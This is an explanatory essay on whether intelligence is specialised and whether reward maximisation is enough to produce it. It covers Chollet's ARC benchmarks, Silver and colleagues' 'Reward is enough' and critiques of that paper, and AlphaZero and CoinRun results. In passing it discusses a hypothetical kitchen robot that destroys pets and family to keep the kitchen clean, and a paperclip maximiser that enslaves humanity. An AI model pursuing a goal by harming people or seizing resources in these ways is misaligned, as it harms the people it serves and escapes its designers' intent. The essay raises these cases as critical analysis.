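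On the octopus's body, Yudkowsky concedes that Chollet may be right about the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. It might resemble the predictor that always gives heads a 73% probability and can't learn anything else. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule after 72 imaginary heads and 26 imaginary tails, which also starts with a strong prior at 73% but can revise it. With the coin that lands heads 7% of the time, the second predictor's estimate would typically fall to 40% after a hundred flips and 13% after a thousand, when its loss would be only about 0.03 bits a flip above the minimum.

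Yudkowsky doesn't think much depends on which is true. He argues that people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to drive cars and fly planes, and that programmers could train a neural network to control its arms. That seems right about human intelligence in general, but it changes the experiment, because Chollet asked about a newborn brain with no education and no console.

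There is some evidence that brains can adapt to new senses. In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a discussion of the essay on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, one commenter mentioned experiments in which gene therapy let monkeys see an additional colour after their brains had developed. They also mentioned added sensors that let people learn a sense of compass direction. These are new senses rather than new limbs, so they make Chollet's prediction less likely but don't settle it.

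Yudkowsky compares the feral children to animals that grow up in the dark. The visual cortex doesn't develop well without light, but it still contains much inherited machinery for seeing. There was no selection pressure for that machinery to work without light, because light was always there. Yudkowsky expects that if a tenth of our ancestors had spent childhood in darkness, a solution would have evolved, perhaps a retina that supplied its own practice images. Human company was just as dependable, so a child's need for it doesn't show how much of human intelligence comes from other people. The cases are also hard to interpret because a child who grows up without people lacks ordinary care as well as culture.

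The fact that humans need culture does not show that a machine would. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed knowledge of the game that people had built up over many generations and that no one person could have reinvented. This refutes the general claim that no single system can outdo what a culture has accumulated. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which most problems lack, so it is unclear how far the result extends beyond games.

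### "Specialised in being AIXI"

Another LessWrong commenter objected to Chollet's use of the word "specialised", writing that by his definition even AIXI would be highly specialised "in the problem of being AIXI".

AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions. If even AIXI is a specialist, then everything is, and we learn nothing about humans by calling them specialised.

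Someone in the same discussion defended Chollet by arguing that no algorithm beats random search on all problems. If general intelligence means the ability to optimise on all of them, this person said, then only random search and its variants are generally intelligent. This argument helps Chollet's critics, because a definition that makes blind guessing more general than a physicist doesn't describe what people were arguing about. The theorem behind the argument also gives every method the same average performance, so it doesn't show that random search is more general than any other method.

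Chollet's use of the word "intelligence" adds to the problem. In AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he describes intelligence as great problem-solving ability meeting a great problem. In his account, Einstein might have remained a patent clerk with only "potential intelligence" if he had never met his problem. If the word covers only abilities that somebody gets to use, intelligence depends on the environment by definition. But people who worry about an intelligence explosion are worried about potential intelligence, and this definition can't show that potential intelligence has a limit.

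### Three readings

"Human intelligence is specialised" could mean only that humans do what humans do, or that some conceivable problem would defeat them. Read this way, the claim is trivially true, and the no-free-lunch theorem and the remark about being an octopus support only this reading. It is equally true of AIXI, so it can't explain why a machine would be unable to improve far beyond us.

Read comparatively, the claim is that humans do badly on some stated range of tasks. That could be false, but the 2017 essay hardly states a range. Its one clear example is living in an octopus's body, which nobody has tested. The feral children are not evidence for this claim, because they failed at ordinary human tasks such as speaking. If the comparison is with octopuses, humans do better at a vast number of things.

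On a causal reading, Chollet's claim is that human skill rests on priors that suit our usual surroundings and fail us elsewhere. The thought experiment addresses this directly, since a brain that expects two hands might be unable to control eight arms. The cases of feral children suggest that human abilities depend on a human upbringing, but not that someone with such an upbringing would be helpless in a strange environment, which Chollet also needs to show.

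Chollet's argument moves from the trivial reading to the causal one by using "specific" in two senses. He first says that one can understand a problem-solving method only in relation to a specific problem, which is true if the "problem" can be as broad as finding regularities in data. He then supposes that intelligence is tied to "a specific environment, a specific upbringing, and a specific problem to solve", and concludes that a better brain wouldn't help much. That conclusion requires the environment and the problem to be narrow, which the theorem doesn't show.

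Chollet's argument isn't only a play on words, because he offers the octopus's body and the feral children as separate evidence. But at most these examples show that a mind needs some built-in knowledge and some experience. Yudkowsky objects that needing some experience is different from needing a lot. He asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body.

In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence. But he argued that simulating a larger and faster population of average humans would accelerate scientific discovery. If so, AI could greatly speed up progress even if human intelligence were as specialised as Chollet believes.

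### Longest paths and four dimensions

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) provides better evidence for the causal reading. It compares the human mind with the human body. Both evolved to solve particular problems and turned out to be useful well beyond them, in activities such as playing the piano or doing linear algebra. Chollet still considers both highly specialised, and this time he names specific tasks.

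People are good at finding a short round trip through a small set of dots on a page, which resembles navigation. When asked for the longest round trip instead, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited dot. People can fit shapes together well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. They also can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads.

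The multiplication example is weak because it shows only that people have a small working memory, which pencil and paper can make up for. The example of four dimensions is more interesting. Mathematicians routinely work with them, but they use algebra because they can't picture the shapes. The round trips are the best evidence of the three. Both versions have the same dots and possible routes, and the success of the simple rule shows that the second version isn't hopeless. The most likely explanation for the difference is that people bring something to the search for short routes that doesn't help with long ones.

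So the causal reading is testable, and it is probably right about some tasks. But these examples don't show that people are unable to learn the unfamiliar tasks. People can learn the simple rule for long routes in a few seconds. Their priors affect how efficiently they find a good method by themselves.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Efficiency is what the 2019 paper goes on to define. Chollet no longer asks how well a system performs. He asks how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise. Written out with some of the symbols simplified, the formula is

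intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ_C P(C) × GD / (priors + experience) ]

For each task, w is the importance the evaluator gives it and θ is the level of skill the system must reach. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and P(C) is the probability of that course. GD is generalisation difficulty, roughly the share of the solution missing from the shortest program that does well on the training examples. "Priors" is the share of the solution the system had at the start. "Experience" is the relevant new information that training offered, measured on the same scale. Information counts again if the system failed to absorb it and had to be shown it again.

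Here is how the central fraction works for three learners that reach the same skill on the same task, with invented numbers:

| Learner | GD | Priors | Experience | GD / (priors + experience) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows little, learns quickly | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Knows little, needs many repetitions | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Has most of the solution built in | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

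All three would get the same mark on an ordinary test of skill. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs Chollet's tests, avoids such tests because developers with unlimited priors or training data can "buy" skill for a system that generalises poorly.

In 2017 Chollet treated the brain's built-in expectations as a reason to think that intelligence couldn't go far outside its usual surroundings. In the 2019 paper he treats innate priors as the source of people's ability to generalise, because they make it possible to learn from a few examples. He also distinguishes generality, the ability to handle unforeseen tasks across the range of human experience, from universality, which would have no such limit. Under this distinction, humans can have a high degree of general intelligence and still be specialised.

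This version is not a tautology. AIXI begins with almost no information about any particular task, so it would score very differently from a chess program over a wide range of tasks, and we would not have to call both of them specialists in being themselves. The claim about humans could also be wrong. If people learned four-dimensional puzzles from as few examples as two-dimensional ones, that would be evidence against it.

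Chollet's measure defines priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of the shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Some critics also doubt that efficiency is the whole of intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it.

Someone also has to choose the range of tasks. Chollet chose tasks that rest on priors he believes all people share, such as a grasp of small numbers and simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. In his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* warns that such a test may measure aptitude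 for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

Because ARC is built on human priors, it can compare machines with humans on the kinds of task humans find familiar, but it can't show how well humans do on unfamiliar kinds, which is what the specialisation claim is about. *ARC-AGI-3 (2026)*, which introduces the third version of the test, reports that people can solve every one of its environments. But its designers built the environments on human priors and used human testers to set the difficulty, so this result is weak evidence of how general human intelligence is.

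### What Chollet has said since

In 2025 Chollet still thought that machines were far behind people by this measure. In the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he said that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, "has plateaued on true generalization". *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition on the second version of his test scored 24% on the private tasks.

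The third version replaced the grids with small games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. At the launch in March 2026, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat because it squares the efficiency. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person to solve a level scores about 1% on it.

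By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests. With its reasoning preserved and at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not artificial general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence.

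Counting actions measures only the "experience" part of Chollet's formula and leaves out Astra's priors, which include whatever it learned in training. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the 2017 claim, that intelligence needs a specific body and upbringing. Astra had no human body or childhood, yet it learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people needed. The result is compatible with a weaker claim, that skill at these games depends on human priors, because Astra could have learned those priors from human writing. Games set in four-dimensional space, or in a world where objects don't persist, would better test whether humans are the specialists. If people needed far more actions in those games than in ordinary games of similar complexity, and a machine with different priors did not, that would strongly support Chollet's causal claim.

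## The 2021 hypothesis that reward is enough, and the charge that it is circular

Researchers usually train programs to recognise objects by using labelled pictures, and to analyse sentences by using sentences that people have already analysed. In *Reward is enough*, published in the journal Artificial Intelligence, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that the single goal of maximising reward could replace such task-specific training, as long as the agent pursues it in a complicated enough world.

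One example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel that acts to minimise its hunger. To do that well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose places to bury them, remember those places and mislead other squirrels about them. Nobody has to reward memory or deception separately, because both help the squirrel eat.

Silver and colleagues suggest that in a rich environment many different rewards, not only sensible ones such as food, would lead to much the same abilities. They imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, invent machinery or found a company.

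An engineer can always produce a particular behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for instance by giving an agent reward for grammatical sentences. Silver and colleagues make the much stronger claim that the pebble collector would learn to talk even though its reward has nothing to do with language.

### A hypothesis and a conjecture

The paper makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, its hypothesis, is that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". This concerns what abilities are for and leaves open where they came from. A squirrel born with all its skills would fit the hypothesis as well as one that had learned them.

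The conjecture is that, in a rich environment, powerful agents that learn by trial and error to maximise reward will become generally intelligent in practice. This is the claim that matters to anyone who wants to build such an agent.

Someone could accept the hypothesis but reject the conjecture, agreeing that a squirrel's memory serves to feed it but arguing that trial and error within one lifetime would never produce that memory. Sutton separated the two claims in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. Hanson thought the paper should have explained how agents build models of the world, and Sutton answered, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

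### From reward to ability

The paper's central argument can be set out in three lines:

1. In this environment, an agent can earn a high reward only if it has certain abilities.
2. This agent earns a high reward.
3. Therefore, this agent has those abilities.

The argument is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be too. So the question is whether the premises are true.

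Premise 1 is less secure than the examples suggest. Silver and colleagues describe a kitchen robot with a reward for cleanliness, which would need social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that the robot could instead destroy the utensils, the pets and the family to keep the kitchen clean forever. He concludes that a designer has to tell the robot beforehand what it must not do. Getting rid of a family also takes some intelligence, but the abilities a reward requires may be quite different from the ones its designer expected.

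The abilities an agent needs in an environment also depend on how far ahead it looks. Suppose the pebble collector can gather 100 pebbles a day by hand. It could instead spend 1,000 days learning to talk, gathering nothing in that time, and then recruit helpers and collect 10,000 a day. With a discount factor of γ per day, gathering by hand forever returns 100/(1 − γ), and learning to talk first returns γ¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000/(1 − γ).

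| Discount per day | Gather by hand | Learn to talk first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 43 |
| 0.999 | 100,000 | 3.7 million |

The beach and the pebbles are the same in both rows, but only the more patient agent has a reason to learn a language. So the choice of goal matters more than the pebble example suggests, at least if the discount counts as part of the goal.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. The paper defines a good agent as one that "performs well at maximising cumulative reward", perhaps using algorithms nobody has discovered yet. This definition makes premise 2 true of every good agent, but we still don't know whether anyone can build one.

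For example, suppose a store of pebbles opens only after 20 correct choices in a row between two levers, with no sign of progress along the way. An agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in a million tries. With 40 choices, it would succeed about once in a trillion tries, or about once every 35,000 years at one try per second. The agent needs to know the sequence to open the store reliably, so premise 1 is true, but that doesn't help it learn the sequence.

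Silver and colleagues accept this. They don't guarantee how much experience a learner will need, and they say that learning can fail in specially constructed environments. They add that real agents can use more than the reward itself, for example by learning to predict what they will observe or by watching somebody else open the store. This is a good answer to the problem of the levers, but it means that the agent learns a great deal from signals other than reward.

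The word "high" also creates a tension between the premises. An agent could collect a few hundred pebbles with very little intelligence, so premise 1 is plausible for language only if a high reward means something like the output of a pebble company. But then premise 2 assumes that the agent can already run such a company. The conjecture that real learners will get that far may be true, but it needs evidence from actual learners, because the abilities required in an environment can't show that a learner will acquire them.

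### Does "a single environment" exclude anything?

Researchers often define generalisation as transferring a solution from one problem to another, such as from photographs to paintings. Silver and colleagues instead treat it as continued success in one complex environment. An animal that eats fruit may meet a new tree every day, and may also face injury or drought, so it must generalise from past experience to keep eating. They explain general intelligence in the same way, arguing that an animal pursuing a single reward over a long life in a rich world must be able to forage, fight and flee.

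However, anyone can combine many environments into one. If the roll of a die decides whether an agent enters a chess game, a maze or a kitchen, the three formally make up a single environment in which the agent doesn't know the roll at the start. Even Legg and Hutter's score, which adds up an agent's performance over all computable environments, is proportional to the agent's expected reward in one combined environment of this kind. Calling an environment "single" therefore excludes nothing, and the claim depends on what "rich" means.

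This makes it hard to say what would count as a failure of the hypothesis. In CoinRun, the agent learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when the experimenters moved it. If the environment includes the levels with moved coins, the agent didn't earn a high reward, so it wasn't a good agent and the result doesn't contradict the hypothesis. If the environment includes only the training levels, the result doesn't contradict the hypothesis either, because the agent didn't need to look for coins in those levels.

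Ruling out this move requires fixing the boundary of the environment in advance, for instance as ten years on a particular stretch of coast. But then the argument covers only the abilities that those ten years demand, and leaves open whether the pebble collector could go on to learn chemistry. Those abilities might bring others with them, as many people believe happened with humans, but that is a further premise, and the paper doesn't argue for it separately.

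The word "single" still implies that engineers don't need to divide an agent's experience into labelled tasks with a separate goal for each, which could turn out to be wrong. The title also gives reward too much credit, since competence depends so heavily on the environment. McGill University's course slides, *Reward is Enough*, suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possible improvement.

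### Opium and Dutch paintings

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat argued in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that the proposal is entirely circular. Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. Roitblat compares this to a scene by Molière in which a student explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to make people sleep. He also compares it to saying that accumulating money is enough to make you wealthy, when being wealthy means having accumulated money.

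Sutton came close to conceding the point in his interview with Hanson, saying that anything with a general ability to earn reward is intelligent "almost by definition". If intelligence is defined that way, reward can't explain it.

Roitblat's charge succeeds against the general statement about intelligence but not against the claims about particular abilities, because "memory" and "language" don't mean "earning reward". It is true by definition that everyone who gets rich in a city has a lot of money. But the claim that they all speak the local language could be false, so we learn something about the city if it is true. The claim that a squirrel needs a good memory to stay fed is informative in the same way.

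His comparison with the psychologist B. F. Skinner is harder to answer. Skinner put rats in a box with a bar that released food when pressed, so the stimulus, the response and the reward were clear. He later used the same terms to explain human speech. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, objected that they had lost their meaning, because "we identify the stimulus when we hear the response." If somebody looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner's theory attributes the word to some subtle property of the painting. If the person had said "Hanging too low" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?", the theory would have attributed those words to some other property.

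Chomsky argues in his review that Skinner's terms apply to almost nothing people say if they keep their laboratory meanings. If the terms are used more loosely, he argues, the theory is no more scientific than ordinary talk about what people think and want.

The same dilemma applies to "reward". In Go the reward is clear, because a program gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing. For the squirrel, Silver and colleagues suggest satiation, but also survival time, freedom from pain or reproductive success. If a squirrel leaves its food to chase a rival, a defender of the hypothesis can always pick a reward that fits.

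Glukhov finds the same problem in economics. The model of "economic man" assumes that people pursue wealth rationally, but Glukhov argues that a typical innovator can expect to gain almost nothing or even lose slightly, and that many criminals would earn more over a lifetime from legal work. One can save the model by adding rewards such as "calling" and "personal fulfillment", but then nobody can say what people are maximising or how they would know. These examples don't refute the 2021 hypothesis, because it doesn't equate reward with money and because people who want money may misjudge their chances. But they show why a defender has to identify the reward by some means other than watching what people do.

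"Reward is enough" answers the comparison with Skinner by saying that a reinforcement learning agent can build and use internal states. Sutton gave a similar answer, adding that he hadn't studied the controversy carefully. This isn't a good answer because, as Glukhov points out, even Skinner's radical behaviourism allowed internal states. Chomsky also said that he objected mainly to the claim that speakers themselves contribute very little, so that a few external factors are enough to predict what they will say, rather than to Skinner's focus on observable behaviour.

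Sutton's distinction between the problem and the solution gives him a better reply. He cites the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the question of what a system computes, and why, from the question of how it does so. Sutton says reward belongs to the what and the why. Such a theory can explain why a squirrel needs a memory while letting that memory be arbitrarily complicated, so it doesn't diminish the squirrel's own contribution. But this reply protects only the hypothesis. The conjecture is about how agents acquire abilities, which depends a great deal on what the learner contributes.

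### Choosing among what is already there

Roitblat's other main objection is that reward can only select among alternatives and can't create them. A mouse in a cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. Even Skinner's pigeons were already inclined to peck at a lit disc and would do so without reward. Roitblat says the designers of artificial agents supply the available actions, as they did for AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself.

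This is right about elementary actions but misleading about combinations of them. Twenty choices between two levers make about a million possible sequences, and reward can select one that no designer thought of. The difficulty is finding that sequence, which brings back the problem of how long learning takes.

Roitblat also accuses Silver and colleagues of treating the learner as a blank slate. That doesn't fit the paper, which says that a newborn gazelle may need to know how to escape a lion before it has had any chance to learn, and that an agent cannot acquire such knowledge from experience. The hypothesis can accommodate this example, since the knowledge still helps keep the gazelle alive. But the example raises a difficulty for the conjecture, because some of what an agent needs may have to come from its prior.

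Another of Roitblat's examples suggests how the hypothesis could be false. St Mark's in Venice has decorated spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces where two arches meet, which exist only because the architect wanted arches. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used them in 1979 to argue that not every feature of an organism exists for a purpose. If some human ability arose in this way and never helped anyone gain a reward, it would be a counterexample to the claim that all abilities serve reward. The hypothesis is therefore falsifiable, provided that we can find out what the reward is.

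### A bird that needs to practise

For some animals, neuroscientists can look for signs of reward in the brain. Chen and Goldberg (2020), in *Actor-critic reinforcement learning in the songbird*, report that when a singing bird unexpectedly hits the right note, its dopamine neurons respond much as a thirsty monkey's do to unexpected juice. These signals then reinforce the variation in the song that came before them. Sutton identifies dopamine with the error in the agent's prediction of reward, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which the agent uses to correct its value estimates, so dopamine probably isn't the reward itself. Still, measuring it gives researchers evidence about what the bird finds rewarding without guessing from its behaviour.

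One of the best objections to the idea that a single reward is enough also uses songbirds. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Steven Byrnes asks the reader to design a reward for a young bird that must learn to sing but also decide how to spend its time. To add invented numbers to his example, suppose that song quality runs from 0 to 1 and an hour of foraging gives a reward of 0.5. A beginner sings at a quality of 0.1 and improves by 0.01 with each hour of practice.

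| Reward for an hour of practice | Beginner gets | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the song | 0.1 | It prefers to forage |
| 1 minus the quality | 0.9 | It practises, but learns to sing badly |
| Improvement in quality | 0.01 | It prefers to forage |

Byrnes's solution, which he says also evolved, is to send different reward signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the song gets more reward for better singing, while the part that decides how to spend the day gets more reward for practising when the song is bad.

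A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Reward is not enough* replied that a bird with a large brain and plenty of time would discover that practice is eventually rewarded. The invented numbers partly support this. If song quality rises by 0.01 an hour until it reaches 0.9, and the discount factor is 0.99 per hour, practising has a return of about 65 and foraging 50. But the bird has to learn this before it gives up, and once it sings well it will keep singing when it should be looking for food. The commenter later withdrew most of the argument and agreed with Byrnes that a perfect reward might be enough in principle but a single, imperfect one might not be in practice.

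Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) describes experiments in which young birds practised alone in a soundproof room. Any attempt at singing activated dopamine signals, and the signals were stronger when a bird sang better than was typical for its age. This suggests a possibility missing from Byrnes's list, that birds get a reward for any practice and a bonus for singing well for their age. Such a reward could keep a beginner practising without teaching it to sing badly. But it would not by itself make an accomplished singer stop practising, and the dopamine may reflect the bird's expectations rather than a fixed standard for each age. These results therefore don't settle whether one reward would be enough.

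Byrnes also argues that an animal shouldn't train all of its brain on reward. He imagines Ned, who wakes up on a camping trip to see a huge spider running towards him. If this bad experience adjusted every part of Ned's brain to make such experiences less likely, he might learn not to go camping, but he might also learn not to open his eyes, or not to recognise spiders. Perception has to be trained for accuracy, and Byrnes thinks the brain does much of this training by prediction rather than reward. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly proposes that evolution probably built many specific training signals for different parts of the brain.

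Byrnes's main complaint is that Silver and colleagues don't say which process they mean. They could mean an outer loop, natural selection over many generations, or an inner loop, learning within one lifetime. Byrnes considers the claim trivial for the outer loop because evolution obviously did produce perception and language, not because the claim is true by definition. He considers it mostly false for the inner loop, because brains also rely on prediction, inborn circuits and several kinds of reward.

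He anticipates the reply that a system with all these parts is just a more sophisticated reinforcement learner. Silver and colleagues can fairly give this reply, since their paper allows agents to learn from predictions and other signals as well as reward. Sutton told Hanson that reward is enough to specify the problem and so "to drive the creation of the model". But if the agent may contain any component that helps, "reward is enough" describes only what the components are for, and an engineer can no longer learn from it how to build the agent.

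### Can one number express every goal?

Silver and colleagues assume that the reward is a single number. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents need several numbers, one for each objective. They object in particular to adding up the objectives with fixed weights, because some good compromises will then never get the highest total.

For example, suppose a robot can work in three ways. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, another scores 0 and 10, and a balanced one scores 4 and 4. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights that add up to 1, the balanced way always gets 4 and at least one of the extremes gets 5 or more, so no choice of weights makes the balanced way best. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores does make it best, because the three ways then get 0, 0 and 4. The example therefore counts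 against weighted sums, but not against single-number rewards in general.

Vamplew and colleagues also think biology makes any single reward implausible. An animal has to deal with pain at once but can put up with hunger for hours, and food is worth more to it when it is hungry. However, an agent's body counts as part of its environment, so the reward for eating can depend on how hungry the body is. The relative value of food and water can then vary while the reward remains a single number.

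Their argument about changing goals is stronger. An agent that tracks speed and care separately can adjust immediately when its owner starts to care more about breakages, whereas one that has seen only a combined score may have to learn again. A single reward might eventually produce an agent that tracks them separately for its own purposes, as evolution produced animals with many drives. Vamplew and colleagues accept this possibility but think building in separate objectives is more practical. They also accept that a single reward is enough for learning, imitation and some use of language, so the remaining dispute is largely about good engineering.

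They also warn that the pebble collector resembles the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. This is a serious reason not to build a pebble collector, but not a reason to doubt that it would be intelligent, since an incompetent one would not be dangerous.

Sutton's older reward hypothesis concerns whether a single number can express *every* goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) settled it by working out exactly what it requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories and between gambles on those histories. A history is everything the agent observes and does.

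Four of their five axioms come from the classical theory of rational choice: completeness, independence, transitivity and continuity. Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Under continuity, if you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate must be exactly as good to you as the banana.

If preferences obey these four axioms, one can assign each history a number, its utility, so that better gambles have higher expected utility. One could then define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But whoever calculates this reward may have to remember everything that has happened. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which in terms of utility says

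u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

A and B are two possible futures, t is a single step, and t·A means that step followed by A. γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. The axiom says that putting the same step before both futures can weaken the preference between them, or remove it, but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences obey all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

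u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and history h. In other words, the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest.

A simple goal that violates the fifth axiom is for an agent to turn left at one of two junctions and right at the other, in either order. The correct second turn depends on the first, so a reward based only on the latest turn cannot express the goal. The reward can express it by also taking the first turn into account, for instance by including a record of that turn in what the agent observes at the second junction.

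Other goals break the classical axioms even with a better record of the past. Vamplew and colleagues mention strict priorities, such as never accepting the slightest extra risk of injury for any saving of time. These violate continuity, because no saving is large enough to compensate for the risk. One can doubt whether anybody really has such a goal, since a taxi that followed this rule would never make a trip. Bowling and colleagues respond to the objection that people often choose irrationally by distinguishing a person's goals from the behaviour that results from pursuing them. Someone can have goals that obey the axioms and still pursue them badly.

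None of this shows whether reward is enough for intelligence. The goal of collecting as many pebbles as possible satisfies all five axioms, so a pebble collector could become generally intelligent even if some human goals can't be expressed as a reward. And even if every goal could be, learners might still fail to achieve the difficult ones.

Hamidi and Deacon suggest that one simple criterion could satisfy many objectives without maximising anything. In the evolutionary algorithms they draw on, a candidate only has to survive until it can reproduce, and it competes mainly within its own niche, which gives unusual candidates time to develop. They argue that natural selection produced flight, sight and hearing in a similar way, without a separate target for each. They also speculate that patterns of activity within one brain might compete and multiply like this, which could give an animal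 several reward functions during its lifetime, but they acknowledge that the mechanism is hypothetical.

If Hamidi and Deacon are right, Silver and colleagues are correct that a single criterion can produce many abilities but wrong to say that those abilities serve to maximise reward. However, Hamidi and Deacon require the search to be "sufficiently open-ended" and to keep generating novelty. Like "rich environment", "sufficiently open-ended" needs a definition that doesn't depend on whether the abilities appear.

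## What agents trained on reward in games and simulated worlds could do elsewhere

Experimenters have to build an environment before they train an agent in it, so they have to decide whether it is rich enough before they see the result. They can also test the agent in situations they kept out of its training. The experiments began with single games and by 2023 covered billions of generated tasks.

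### One method, three players

Four years before "Reward is enough", *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. In training, AlphaZero simulated 800 continuations before each move. It then adjusted the network to bring the move probabilities closer to the search results and the estimate closer to the game's actual outcome. The only reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

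| Game | Training games | Training time | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs for chess and shogi, relied on evaluation rules refined by hand. AlphaZero used the same algorithm and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of random noise that encouraged it to explore.

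But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, each starting from random numbers. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. The chess network couldn't play Go at all without alterations, because it chooses among 4,672 ways of moving a piece on an 8 × 8 board and has no output for placing a stone on a 19 × 19 one. AlphaZero therefore shows that one method can learn several games, but not that learning one game helps with another.

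Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero's learning *tabula rasa*, meaning that it started with no knowledge of the games except their rules. In his TechTalks article, Roitblat replies that the designers had built in a great deal. AlphaZero didn't have to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that it couldn't pile up the stones or throw the board on the floor. Its designers chose the form of the input and output, made it play against itself and gave it a method for searching the tree of possible moves.

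The AlphaZero paper has a similar list, but adds that the network's structure matches the grid of the board and that the typical number of legal moves sets the exploration noise. The most valuable item is probably the rules, because they let AlphaZero work out exactly where any sequence of moves would lead before playing it. Animals have no such simulator of the world. But neither list includes any information about which moves are good. AlphaZero discovered that for itself, along with the twelve openings that people play most often.

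Roitblat also doubts that AlphaZero could learn Monopoly or parchisi. Both use dice, whereas in AlphaZero's three games each move has a single result that the program can calculate. This is a fair criticism of AlphaZero, but a different learner might not have the same limit.

### How many levels an agent needs

An agent can fail to generalise even within one game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, created CoinRun to measure this. They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and then tested them on new levels from the same generator. Every agent had 256 million steps of practice. These are the results for the better of their two main networks:

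| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An agent with 100 levels could practise each for an average of 2.56 million steps. An agent with an unlimited supply of levels played about 2 million of them and averaged only 128 steps on each, yet it did far better on levels it had not seen before. The reward was the same in every case, so the difference came from the variety of levels.

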